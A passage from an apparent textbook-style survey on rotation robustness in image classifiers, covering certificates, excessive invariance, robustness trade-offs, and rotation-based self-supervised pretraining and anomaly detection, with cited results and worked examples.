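Dropout switches off random neurons during training to prevent the network from memorising its examples. The first two networks were accurate on unaltered photographs, but the program could prove almost nothing about them. A width of 180° means the steering angle could be anywhere from hard left to hard right. The limits may just be very loose, so this doesn't show that a small tilt would make these networks steer so badly. Training for certification gave a narrow range and better accuracy on unaltered photographs than training with random rotations alone.

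Even a narrow range of steering angles for every photograph wouldn't prove that a car stays on the road. The steering angle affects where the car goes next and therefore what its camera sees. Small errors that are harmless in one frame could add up over many frames, so a proof about the whole drive would have to include the car's movement.

### The label that the proof takes as given

All of these methods need someone to supply the correct answer and the range of angles over which it stays correct. The programs compare scores for one fixed class c at every angle, so they cannot detect that the correct class has changed. If a digit reader outputs 6 at every angle, a program could certify that answer for a full rotation, including the angles at which it is wrong.

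Choosing a range therefore means assuming that the correct answer stays the same throughout it. For MNIST, the TSS certificates cover tilts of up to 50°, well beyond the 30° mentioned earlier as a plausible limit for ordinary handwriting. They are useful only if people would still read the tilted digits the same way. The steering certificates assume that a photograph tilted by 2° calls for the same steering angle as a level one, which is reasonable for such a small tilt.

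If the correct answer changes in a known way, developers can certify each part of the range separately. For a printed 6, they could ask for a proof that the output is 6 from −30° to 30° and another that it is 9 from 150° to 210°. The same programs can handle both requests, because only the angle range and the class c differ.

When the camera moves, the correct answer can also change because an object leaves the picture. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels takes pictures 400 pixels wide, and a distant runway is in the middle of the frame. After the camera turns about 22°, the runway is no longer visible. A certificate that the network answers "runway visible" for every turn of up to 30° would prove that the network is wrong for the last 8°.

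## Stable predictions that should have changed

A network that still outputs "runway visible" after the runway has left the picture shows excessive invariance, meaning that its output stays the same although the true label has changed. This failure is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. If y(x) is the true label of an image x, f(x) is the model's output, and x* is an altered copy of x, the two failures are:

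| Failure | True label | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial example | y(x*) = y(x) | f(x*) ≠ f(x) |
| Excessive invariance | y(x*) ≠ y(x) | f(x*) = f(x) |

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, point out that the same mistake can be seen as a wrong change in the output or a wrong failure to change, depending on the starting image. Suppose a digit reader recognises an upright printed 6 and an upright printed 9, but outputs 6 when the 9 is tilted by 10°. If the starting image is the 9, the output changed when it should have stayed the same. But the tilted 9 is also a 6 turned by 190°, so if the starting image is the 6, the output stayed the same when it should have changed.

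A classifier can change its prediction when it shouldn't or keep it when it should change, and testing for only one of these failures can miss the other. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A classifier has to identify a point's sphere from its distance to the centre, but it ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. It still gets almost every test point right. An attacker can slide a point along the outer sphere until much of its distance lies in the ignored coordinates, and the classifier then assigns it to the inner sphere. The attacker can also push a point from the inner sphere to the outer one along the ignored coordinates without changing the output. In this example, unwanted changes occur only for points that start on the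 outer sphere and missing changes only for points that start on the inner one.

### New content with the same scores

The 2018 paper studied what a classifier ignores by using an invertible network, which loses no information about the image. An ordinary classifier reduces an image to a few class scores, which aren't enough to recover it. The invertible network turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image has pixel values, and running the network backwards restores the image. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the class scores and the rest play no part in the prediction. The network's error rate was 29.5%, between those of a ResNet-18 (30.4%) and a ResNet-50 (24.7%).

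The researchers took the class scores from one image, a, and the unused numbers from another, b, and ran the network backwards:

$$x^*=F^{-1}\big(z_{\text{scores}}(a),\,z_{\text{unused}}(b)\big)$$

The resulting picture looked like b, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as a. If a shows a dog and b shows a teapot, people see a teapot, but the network gives all 1,000 classes the same probabilities as it did for the dog picture.

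A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a huge number of images must share any given set of 1,000 scores. Surprisingly many of them look like natural photographs of something else. A ResNet-152, which isn't invertible, failed in the same way when the researchers searched for images with nearly matching scores.

The scores evidently depended on only a small part of what people use to tell the classes apart. In the digit experiments, a separate classifier given only the unused numbers identified the digits even better than the network's own scores did. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the usual training loss, which rewards correct answers but does not encourage the use of more features once a few are enough.

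In one experiment, each training image had an added pixel whose position revealed the digit's class. A ResNet made no errors on images with the pixel, but without it the error rate rose to 73.8%, although the digits looked almost the same. An invertible network had an error rate of 57.1% without the pixel. A new loss that penalised class information in the outputs not used for classification reduced this to 34.7%.

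### Digits that people relabel and networks do not

Excessive invariance is easy to find when an image may change by any amount, because any digit that a classifier mistakes for an 8 counts as an altered 8 whose predicted label should have changed. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) therefore looked for failures among small changes, including changes for which a certificate guaranteed that the prediction would stay the same.

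Their program started with an MNIST digit, such as an 8, and searched the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then altered the 8 to resemble that match. One version changed as few pixels as possible, about 26 out of 784 on average. Another could change every pixel, but by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

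Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. Everyone agreed on the label for 98% of the unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. This happened for 55% of the digits with few changed pixels, 21% with a limit of 0.3 and 37% with a limit of 0.4. Alterations made by hand succeeded for 26% of digits at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4.

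The table shows how often (in per cent) three networks agreed with people on digits that people had relabelled. All three were 99% accurate on unaltered digits.

| Change | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained, up to 0.3 per pixel | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels | 80 | 56 | 47 |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 51 | 16 | 8 |

Agreement is higher at 0.4 than at 0.3 because a larger change is more likely to alter a network's output as well. Binary-ABS turns every pixel black or white before classifying the image, which removes most small changes but can also remove a stroke that people can see. If someone turns a 1 into a 4 by adding grey strokes of brightness 0.4, a cutoff of 0.5 turns those strokes black again.

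The researchers also tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits the program altered within this limit, the network's output matched the original label 96% of the time but people's new labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the digits altered by hand, its output matched people's labels 12% of the time. People had relabelled 37% of the first group and 88% of the second, so a network that almost never changed its output would get roughly these scores. The certificates were mathematically correct, but they relied on the assumption that the true label stayed the same.

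Networks trained to withstand larger pixel changes agreed with people less often on the relabelled digits. Tramèr and colleagues think such training can succeed because the MNIST digits are all centred and straightened, so even crude features predict the label. For instance, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and small changes hardly affect that number. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training made networks agree with people more often, but those trained to withstand large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

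The experiment covered only MNIST because it was the only image collection with networks that could withstand such large changes. The researchers also mention a contrary result, that in networks robust to pixel changes, it is hard to find two images with different content and nearly identical scores. A network's scores can therefore differ between two images even when its label stays the same.

### Why one distance does not work for every image

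Tramèr and colleagues argue that no choice of limit would have ruled out both kinds of failure. Their argument has four steps:

1. Every image in question has a true label, which people can supply.
2. Developers choose one measure of distance between images and train the network to keep its output the same within a distance ε of each training image.
3. For some image x, there is an image x₂ with a different label that is no further away than another image x₁ with the same label as x.
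4. If ε is too small to reach x₂, it doesn't reach x₁ either, so the network may get x₁ wrong. If ε does reach x₂, a network that labels x correctly and is stable over the whole range must get x₂ wrong.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but in the last step errors are unavoidable only when ε is large. When ε is small, they are still possible. The argument shows that stability within a fixed distance isn't enough to make a classifier label everything correctly. Such a classifier could still exist, since one premise is that people label everything correctly.

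The third step is the most open to doubt, but it's easy to confirm for ordinary distances, such as the square root of the summed squared differences used in the previous section. In a colour photograph, a patch of 20 × 20 pixels could hide a small bird, and changing each of its 1,200 values by 0.5 moves the image by about 17. Spread over all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 photograph, the same distance allows a change of only 0.045 per value, which is hard to notice. The researchers show a real case in which replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple moved the image by 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible.

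They also prove that finding a distance without this problem is as hard as finding a perfect classifier. If images with the same label were always closer to each other than to images with different labels, we could classify every image correctly by storing one example per class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example.

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, tested the same premise on ImageNet. They altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with the same maximum change to any pixel (240 out of 255 brightness levels). Noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation did not change the true label, but the fourth alteration turned the photograph into an image of a different class.

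Their remedy is to measure a change by its direction as well as its size. For an image x, a direction u is unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. If g(x, u) is the distance at which this happens, the threat from a change δ is

$$d(x,\delta)=\max_{u}\ \frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{g(x,u)},$$

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ goes in the direction u. Suppose there is one unsafe direction and the label changes after a distance of 10. A change of size 8 straight along that direction has a threat of 0.8, and one of the same size at a right angle has a threat of 0. Since nobody knows the true boundary, the program estimates the unsafe directions from training images of other classes. The measure is therefore only as good as those images.

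### From pixel changes to angles

The third premise can also fail for rotations. In many plain typefaces, a quarter turn changes an N into a Z, but a half turn, though larger, preserves the label N.

When a printed 6 and a printed 9 are exact half turns of each other, a certificate over ±180° forces an error. The certificate guarantees the same output at every rotation in that range, so a digit reader that outputs 6 for the upright 6 must also output 6 for the upright 9. The bound given earlier shows how many errors such a reader must make.

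A certificate over ±30° causes no such conflict. We can calculate where the conflict begins if the digits themselves arrive tilted by up to 30° either way and each has a certificate for a further α degrees. Measured from an upright 6, the output must then be 6 from −(30° + α) to 30° + α, and 9 from 150° − α to 210° + α. These ranges meet when

$$30^\circ+\alpha=150^\circ-\alpha,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha=60^\circ.$$

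One classifier can satisfy both requirements only below 60°. The ±50° certificates that Li and colleagues computed for MNIST are below this limit. For handwritten digits, the forced error also depends on people reading an upside-down 6 as a 9, which we can check only by asking them.

The MNIST results for pixel changes suggest that training for stability under wide rotations makes networks miss real changes of meaning, even where that stability doesn't force an error. This is an inference, because the only rotations Tramèr and colleagues used were small and kept the label. The effect could also be weaker for rotations, because they vary only by angle and people can check the true label at each step.

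### Whether the range is to blame

One reply to this argument is that stability itself does no harm and developers chose the wrong range of permitted changes. Muthukumar and colleagues likewise describe the problem as a badly specified set of permitted changes. They note that standard robust accuracy measures stability instead of correctness, because it compares the output for the altered image with the original image's label.

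*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) supports this reply with an experiment on CIFAR-10. The best network reached 73.71% accuracy under a standard set of pixel attacks. People also failed to classify many of the altered images it got wrong, so the attacks had apparently produced images without a clear label, which would make a score of 100% neither possible nor desirable.

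The same problem would distort a rotation test over ±180°. If a digit reader outputs 6 for an upright 6 and correctly switches to 9 when the digit is upside down, the test counts the switch as a failure. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) makes a related distinction for simple classifiers, between attacks that leave the true label unchanged and attacks that change it. It treats the standard robust error as an upper limit on a model's vulnerability to the first kind.

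Researchers can also measure how much of a model's stability is unwanted. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) does this for networks that classify points joined by links, and calls the unwanted share over-robustness:

$$R^{\text{over}}=1-\frac{\text{stability while the label holds}}{\text{total stability}}$$

Suppose a digit reader outputs 6 for tilts of up to 120°, but people accept the digit as a 6 only up to 60°. Applying the over-robustness measure to these angles gives 1 − 60/120, or 50%.

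A better range removes the forced errors, but some excessive invariance may remain. In the MNIST experiment, even networks trained to resist pixel changes below 0.1 were more prone to excessive invariance than an ordinary network, although such small changes should rarely alter a digit's label. There is still little evidence about large changes. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large alterations that leave a model's predicted label unchanged, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes carries over to them.

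### Rotation robustness and pixel robustness

Even when the range is right, increasing robustness to rotation can reduce robustness to pixel changes. In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10, where an upside-down car is still a car. The table gives the networks' accuracy in per cent. The pixel attack could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, and the rotations were by random angles of up to 180° in either direction.

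| Training | Unaltered | Pixel attack | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 | under 0.1 | 34.0 |
| Rotated images | 85.0 | 0.0 | 83.8 |
| Pixel attacks | 80.1 | 44.9 | 33.1 |
| Pixel attacks on rotated images | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.7 |
| The same, with gradually harder changes | 65.0 | 36.0 | 61.4 |

Adding rotations to training with pixel attacks lowered accuracy under attack by 12 percentage points and accuracy on unaltered images by more than 25. Training on the two kinds of change one after the other didn't help, because the network lost its robustness to the first kind. Gradually widening the range of angles and increasing the size of the pixel changes recovered part of the loss.

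The table is weaker evidence that training with pixel attacks makes networks less robust to rotation, since such training lowered accuracy on rotated images by only 0.9 points. In other experiments, however, Kamath and colleagues found that as they trained with larger pixel changes, a smaller share of predictions stayed the same under rotation.

They also prove a trade-off in a simplified setting. Each example has a central value that matches its label with probability p, and d other values that each give a faint hint. A rotation rearranges the other values. If accuracy under pixel attacks is at least 1 − η, then

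$$\text{accuracy under random rotations}\ \le\ \frac{\eta\,p}{1-p}.$$

With p = 0.6 and an accuracy of 50% under attack, accuracy under rotations can be at most 0.5 × 0.6/0.4, or 75%.

The *Supplementary Material* notes that a small pixel attack in this setting can have the same effect as a rotation, which isn't usually true of photographs. The attack can also make all the faint hints match those of the other class. It's therefore debatable whether the true label has stayed the same, so the theorem may itself depend on a range that is too wide.

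*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) found a similar conflict for cyclic shifts. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If shifts must not affect the result, every pixel needs the same weight, so only the average brightness counts. Suppose such a classifier must distinguish a black image of 784 pixels from the same image with one white pixel. The sums are 0 and 1, so brightening every pixel of the black image by 0.5/784, or about 0.0006, brings it to the halfway point. A classifier that looked only at the pixel that differs would tolerate changes of up to 0.5.

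*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) tested several ways to train networks to be robust to both kinds of perturbation. In all but one setting, the best of these methods did worse than networks trained for that setting alone.

But building rotation symmetry into a network doesn't have to make it more vulnerable. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) reports that some rotation-equivariant networks withstood pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 better than an ordinary network, without adversarial training. A version that also handled changes of size did worse than the ordinary network on corrupted images. These results don't contradict those of Kamath and colleagues, who found that equivariant networks became less robust to pixel attacks as the range of rotations in their training grew. The loss of robustness may come more from training on widely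 rotated images than from the symmetry built into the layers.

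## Rotations and flips in learning without labels

The classifiers in the previous section learned from labelled images, but labelling a large collection is slow and expensive. Developers therefore often start with pretraining, in which a network learns from unlabelled images. The aim is a good representation, which is the list of numbers, or features, that the network computes for each image. A small classifier then learns the actual task from the features of a limited number of labelled images. A linear classifier only computes weighted sums of the features, so its accuracy depends heavily on the representation and is a common measure of its quality.

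Training without labels still needs a goal, and rotations can supply one in three ways. Given a photograph of a dog and an upside-down copy, we can train the network to identify how far each picture has been rotated, to give both pictures the same representation, or to give them clearly different ones. Identifying the rotation or giving the pictures different representations requires features that depend on orientation, while giving them the same representation requires features that don't.

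### Identifying the angle

Gidaris and colleagues turned every training image by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and trained a network to identify the angle. If x_y is the image turned by angle number y, and F^y is the probability the network gives to that angle, the loss for one image is

$$\text{loss}(x)=-\frac14\sum_{y=1}^{4}\log F^{y}(x_y).$$

The program that rotates the images also labels them, so people don't have to. Researchers call this a pretext task because they want the features the network learns and don't need its answers.

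To detect that a photograph of a dog is upside down, a network has to find the dog, recognise its head or legs, and have learned how dogs usually appear in photographs. Maps of the regions that most influenced the network showed eyes, noses, tails and heads, roughly the same regions that influenced a network trained to recognise objects. The method depends on most photographs being upright, which gives the network a standard for judging the angle.

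On CIFAR-10, the researchers kept the first two blocks of layers from a network trained to predict rotation angles and trained a third block with class labels. This network was 91.16% accurate, compared with 92.80% for one trained entirely with labels and 72.50% when the first two blocks had random weights. With fewer than 1,000 labelled images per class, pretraining on angles gave better results than using labels alone. On ImageNet, the gap between pretraining on angles and training with labels was wider. Classifiers using features from the fourth layer reached 50.0% with the first method and 59.7% with the second.

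The choice of angles also mattered. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when a small non-linear classifier used the features.

| Angles in the pretext task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 89.06% |
| All eight multiples of 45° | 88.51% |
| 0°, 180° | 87.46% |
| 90°, 270° | 85.52% |

Gidaris and colleagues think that two angles give the network too little to learn, and that eight are harder to tell apart and may leave traces of interpolation in the images. The network trained only on 90° and 270° never saw an upright picture in pretraining, although the later task used upright pictures.

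When a picture has no clear orientation, such as a plain disc, the network's best output is a probability of 25% for each of the four angles. The loss is then log 4, or about 1.39, however good the features are. A playing card looks the same after a half turn, so the best output is 50% for each of two angles, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Gravel photographs also lack a clear orientation, so a network would learn very little from predicting their rotation.

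### Why recognising the object helps

It isn't obvious why this task should produce features useful for classification. The program chooses angles without regard to what a picture shows, so the angle by itself gives no information about the class. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning*, explain the connection with an effect that statisticians call explaining away, in which two unrelated causes become related once we know their joint result.

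Suppose a collection has equal numbers of upright lamp posts and flat crocodiles, and a program turns half of the pictures, chosen at random, by 90°. If we know only that a picture contains a long vertical shape, it is equally likely to show an unturned lamp post or a turned crocodile. If we also know that the shape is a crocodile, we can tell that the program turned the picture.

In symbols, let A be the angle, C the class and Z the features the network has computed. H measures uncertainty, and the amount that the class adds to our knowledge of the angle is

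$$I(A;C\mid Z)=H(A\mid Z)-H(A\mid Z,C).$$

In the example, the uncertainty about the angle is 1 bit without the class and 0 bits with it, so the class provides 1 bit of information. Wang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the information provided by the class is almost never exactly zero. Learning classes can therefore help a network identify angles, although the proof doesn't show how much it helps with real photographs.

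They also tested the idea directly. Giving a network class labels during pretraining made it slightly better at identifying angles. Training it to remove class information from its features made it clearly worse, though still better than guessing. Other cues, such as a bright sky along one edge of the picture, can also reveal the angle.

### Why flips behave differently

Wang and colleagues compared seven pretext tasks on CIFAR-10. In each, a network had to identify how a program had changed the picture, and a linear classifier then used the network's features to recognise objects. Quarter turns and top-to-bottom flips led to more than 60% accuracy. Left-right flips, conversion to grey, blurring, inverted colours and rearranged tiles did not significantly improve on a network with random weights, which scored 34%.

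The grey pictures were too easy to identify, since a network only has to check for colour. Left-right flips were too hard. The network remained bad at detecting them throughout training, and class labels hardly helped. If we know that a picture shows a horse, we still don't know which way the horse faced in the original. Networks can detect flips in photographs of people from details such as text and shirt buttons, as described earlier, but the small CIFAR-10 pictures of animals and vehicles contain few such details. By contrast, a horse with its legs in the air has clearly been rotated or flipped top to bottom.

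The 60% here was measured differently from the 89% that Gidaris and colleagues report for the same photographs. They used a non-linear classifier and took features from the second of four blocks. When they took features from the last block, accuracy fell to 61.73%, presumably because the last layers are specialised for predicting angles. The final layer of a network pretrained this way is therefore not necessarily the most useful one.

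Doing well on the pretext task does not guarantee good features either. Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary 18-layer network with one whose layers are equivariant to quarter turns. They also varied how much the program altered the pictures before the network identified the angle.

| Other changes to the pictures | Network | Angles identified in training | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
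| None | Ordinary | 99.98% | 56.92% |
| None | Equivariant | 100.00% | 72.32% |
| Crops and left-right flips | Ordinary | 97.71% | 57.32% |
| Crops and left-right flips | Equivariant | 99.97% | 82.54% |
| Strong changes to crop and colour | Ordinary | 83.26% | 59.06% |
| Strong changes to crop and colour | Equivariant | 91.98% | 82.26% |

Both networks in the first pair of rows identified angles almost perfectly, but their classification accuracy differed by more than 15 percentage points. Strong changes made the angles harder to identify but improved the ordinary network's features a little, probably by hiding cues unrelated to the object. The equivariant network's features turn with the picture, but it receives only one picture and still has to learn which orientation is upright.

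### Matching a picture with its rotated copy

Contrastive learning takes the opposite approach to orientation when it treats rotated copies of an image as matches. The best-known method is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. SimCLR makes two altered versions of each photograph in a batch, for example with different crops and colours. It trains the network to give the two versions similar representations and to keep them apart from the versions of all other photographs.

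Let z_i and z_j be the representations of the two versions. Their similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a batch of N photographs, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where k runs over the other 2N − 1 versions in the batch and τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity.

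With two photographs, the loss compares each version with its partner and with the two versions of the other photograph. If the similarity is 0.9 to the partner and 0.1 and −0.2 to the other two, and τ is 0.5, the three exponentials are 6.05, 1.22 and 0.67. The fraction is then 6.05/7.94, or 0.76, and the loss is 0.27. Training lowers the loss by making partners more similar and versions of different photographs less similar.

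The program's changes to the pictures determine what the network learns to ignore. SimCLR's standard recipe includes random crops, colour changes, blurring and left-right flips. The flips push the network to represent left and right hands alike, which is harmless for recognising hands but unhelpful for telling left from right. Chen and colleagues tested rotations but left them out of the standard recipe.

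With this recipe, SimCLR did much better than identifying angles. A linear classifier on ImageNet reached 69.3% accuracy with features from a SimCLR network of 24 million parameters, compared with 55.4% using features from a network trained to identify angles, which had a different design and 86 million parameters.

Later experiments show how much rotations can harm contrastive learning. In *Equivariant Contrastive Learning*, Dangovski, Jing and colleagues (2021) added quarter turns to the changes that SimCLR must ignore on CIFAR-10. Linear accuracy fell from 92.0% to 86.3%, even though the rotations didn't change any true labels.

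One explanation is that a network that ignores orientation loses a useful cue for recognising objects that nearly always appear upright. Another is that it uses part of its capacity on sideways and upside-down pictures that never appear in the test. The drop in accuracy doesn't come only from the way contrastive learning uses rotations, because rotating images can cause a similar one in training with labels. Moon, Kim and Heo (2022), in *Tailoring Self-Supervision for Supervised Learning*, found that rotating the labelled training images lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.01% to 92.76%.

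A network trained to match rotated copies can still retain information about the angle. During pretraining, SimCLR has a small extra network, called the projection head, between the representation and the loss, which developers later discard. Chen and colleagues pretrained a network to ignore quarter turns, among other changes, and then trained other small networks to identify the angle from its features. These networks were right 67.6% of the time with features from before the projection head, but only 25.6% with features from after it, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Most of the invariance to rotation therefore came from the head. Features from before the head were also generally more than 10 percentage points better for classification, and the researchers suspect that this is because the head removes information such as colour and orientation.

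### Treating rotated copies as different images

The same loss can push rotated copies away from the original if we add them to the pictures that the network must separate from it. In the example with two photographs, suppose an upside-down copy has a similarity of 0.8 to the original. It adds exp(1.6), or 4.95, to the bottom of the fraction, which raises the loss from 0.27 to 0.76. The network can lower the loss again only by learning features that distinguish upright pictures from upside-down ones.

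This is reasonable for a dog but not for gravel. Miyai and colleagues therefore use their test for a clear orientation, in which a network has to identify quarter turns, to decide for each image whether its rotated copies should be matches or contrasts. They stop training this network before it begins to memorise individual pictures, and measure its uncertainty about an image as the entropy of the four probabilities,

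$$H(p)=-\sum_{y=1}^{4}p_y\log p_y,$$

which is 0 if the network is certain and 1.39 if all four angles are equally likely.

A second round of training sharpens the division. If an image's entropy is more than 0.2 above the midpoint of 0.69, training pushes it higher. If it is more than 0.2 below the midpoint, training pushes it lower, and the network continues to learn angles only from these low-entropy images. At the end, the program averages the entropy over an image's four quarter-turn versions. If the average is above 0.89, the program treats the rotated copies as matches. Otherwise, it treats them as contrasts.

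Suppose the network gives the four angles probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 for a dog, and 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 for a flower seen from above. If the entropy is the same for the other three versions of each picture, the average entropies are 0.17 and 1.33, so the program treats the dog's rotated copies as contrasts and the flower's as matches. A playing card's ideal entropy is 0.69, which is below the threshold, so the program would wrongly train the network to separate the card from a half-turned copy that looks identical. The method makes one decision per image, but the card would need one decision for half turns and another for quarter turns.

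The table shows linear accuracy in per cent for 18-layer networks. MoCo v2 is another contrastive method, which keeps a long queue of earlier pictures to use as contrasts.

| Images and method | No rotations | All copies match | All copies contrast | Chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, MoCo v2 | 62.74 | 57.18 | 62.75 | 63.18 |
| CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 62.71 | 61.12 | 61.73 | 63.42 |
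| Tiny ImageNet, MoCo v2 | 34.33 | 30.76 | 34.60 | 35.78 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SimCLR | 35.91 | 35.74 | 36.59 | 37.17 |

Matching all copies lowered accuracy every time. Using them all as contrasts helped in some settings and hurt in others. Choosing per image was best in all four rows. Across all the SimCLR and MoCo v2 networks, it gained 0.44 to 1.45 percentage points over using no rotations. On CIFAR-100, MoCo v2 reached 62.92% with only the matches and 63.18% with the contrasts too, so both parts seem to contribute. But these differences are small, and each main result is an average of only three runs.

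Nobody has recorded which images in these collections have a clear orientation, so the sorting cannot be checked directly. Miyai and colleagues varied the share of images treated as having no clear orientation, and the share their method had chosen was close to the best. They warn that the method considers only how hard the angle is to identify. In a photograph of a ball on a lawn, for example, the horizon could reveal the angle even though the ball has no upright position. They expect large collections such as ImageNet to require better sorting, because these contain many pictures with informative backgrounds or several objects.

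### Ignoring some changes and identifying others

Dangovski and colleagues found a way to use contrastive learning and angle prediction together. Their network learns to ignore crops, colours and left-right flips through the contrastive loss, and also has to identify quarter turns. Training minimises

$$\ell_{\text{contrastive}}+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{angle}},$$

where λ sets the weight of the second task. The two losses share the same features but have separate heads. To save computation, the program uses smaller crops for the angle task than for the contrastive task.

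They chose the changes for each part by running tests on CIFAR-10. They started from SimCLR with crops only and added one further change at a time, training the network either to ignore it or to identify it. Ignoring left-right flips and conversion to greyscale gave better features than identifying them. Identifying the change worked better for quarter turns, top-to-bottom flips, rearranged tiles, blurring and inverted colours. The last three had each been almost useless as the only pretext task in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, so a task can apparently be a useful addition even if it isn't enough by itself.

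The full method raised linear accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.0% to 94.1% for SimCLR, and from 91.6% to 94.2% for SimSiam, a similar method that uses no contrasting pictures. On the large photographs of ImageNet, the gains were consistent but modest. Three methods improved by between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points after 100 passes through the training data, and SimCLR improved from 71.9% to 72.5% after 800 passes.

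Developers can instead keep separate representations and choose between them once they know the later task. Dangovski and colleagues describe two earlier designs of this kind. Feng and colleagues trained one part of the representation to identify quarter turns and another to ignore them. Xiao and colleagues gave each type of change its own set of features, which had to ignore all the other types. A task that depends on orientation could then use the features that retain it.

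Dangovski and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea by training half of the features to ignore quarter turns and the other half to identify them. SimCLR's accuracy with this split was 91.3%, slightly below the 92.0% without rotations. They conclude that a representation should be either sensitive or insensitive to a given change. But they tested this on upright photographs, where features that ignore rotation are of little use. Those features might be more useful on a collection that mixes upright objects with objects seen from above.

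Pretraining may benefit from features that depend on orientation even if the correct answer never does. Photonic crystals are materials with a repeating pattern that controls how light travels through them. Dangovski and colleagues trained networks to predict the density of states, an optical property of these crystals, from a picture of one unit of the pattern. Under the laws of physics, rotating or flipping the pattern doesn't change this property.

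In one of their two collections, every pattern was its own mirror image. A half turn preserves this symmetry but a quarter turn disturbs it, so they trained the network to identify only whether a pattern had been turned sideways. After fine-tuning with 3,000 labelled patterns, the error was 3.09%, compared with 3.12% for ordinary contrastive pretraining and 3.14% when the network had to ignore quarter turns. These differences are tiny but exceed the reported variation between runs. Presumably the task taught the network about the patterns' structure, and fine-tuning then taught it to ignore orientation where necessary.

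### Recognising unusual images

The ability to identify rotation angles is also useful after training. A network that learned to identify them only from photographs of cars should do it well for new cars and less well for other things. Golan and El-Yaniv used this difference to detect anomalies, which are images unlike those in the training collection. Their method transforms an image in known ways and scores it by how well the network identifies each transformation.

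A simple version uses the four quarter turns. The program turns the image by each angle, records the probability the network gives to that angle, and averages the four probabilities. The table shows invented probabilities for a network trained on upright cars.

| Image | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright car | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Cat | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
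| Gravel | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Upside-down car | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

If the program reports every image with a score below 0.6, it accepts the upright car and reports the other three. The upside-down car has the lowest score because the network's confident predictions of its angle are always half a turn off. Reporting it is a false alarm if someone just scanned an ordinary photograph the wrong way up. The program could also miss a car with a broken headlight, because the damage doesn't make the angle harder to identify.

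The score works only if normal images have a clear orientation. If the training images are photographs of gravel, normal gravel scores about 0.25, and anything else may too. Woven cloth might score slightly higher because its threads can reveal a quarter turn, but if the cloth looks the same after a half turn, even a flawless piece would score no more than 0.5.

CSI, a method that Tack, Mo and colleagues published in 2020, combines contrastive learning with this kind of prediction. It treats transformed copies as separate images if the transformation makes them look unlike the original collection. The researchers choose the transformation by checking how easily a detector trained on the original images can tell the copies from the originals. By this test, quarter turns work well for photographs of cars or animals but poorly for textures, because turned gravel looks like any other gravel.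 A change that damages the fine structure, such as blurring, is more promising for textures.

Moon and colleagues measured how unfamiliar rotated pictures are to a network by dividing its accuracy on altered images by its accuracy on the originals. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on upright pictures was 58% as accurate on pictures rotated by quarter turns as on the originals. This drop is a problem if the aim is to classify the altered pictures correctly, but for CSI, a transformation is useful when its results differ greatly from the normal images.

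The same paper compares ways to use classifiers trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes to detect foreign images. A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random foreign image as more unusual than a random CIFAR-10 image, so guessing gives 50%.

| Foreign images | Ordinary classifier | With angle prediction |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 84.6% | 96.1% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 90.9% | 97.3% |
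| CIFAR-100 photographs | 83.5% | 89.1% |

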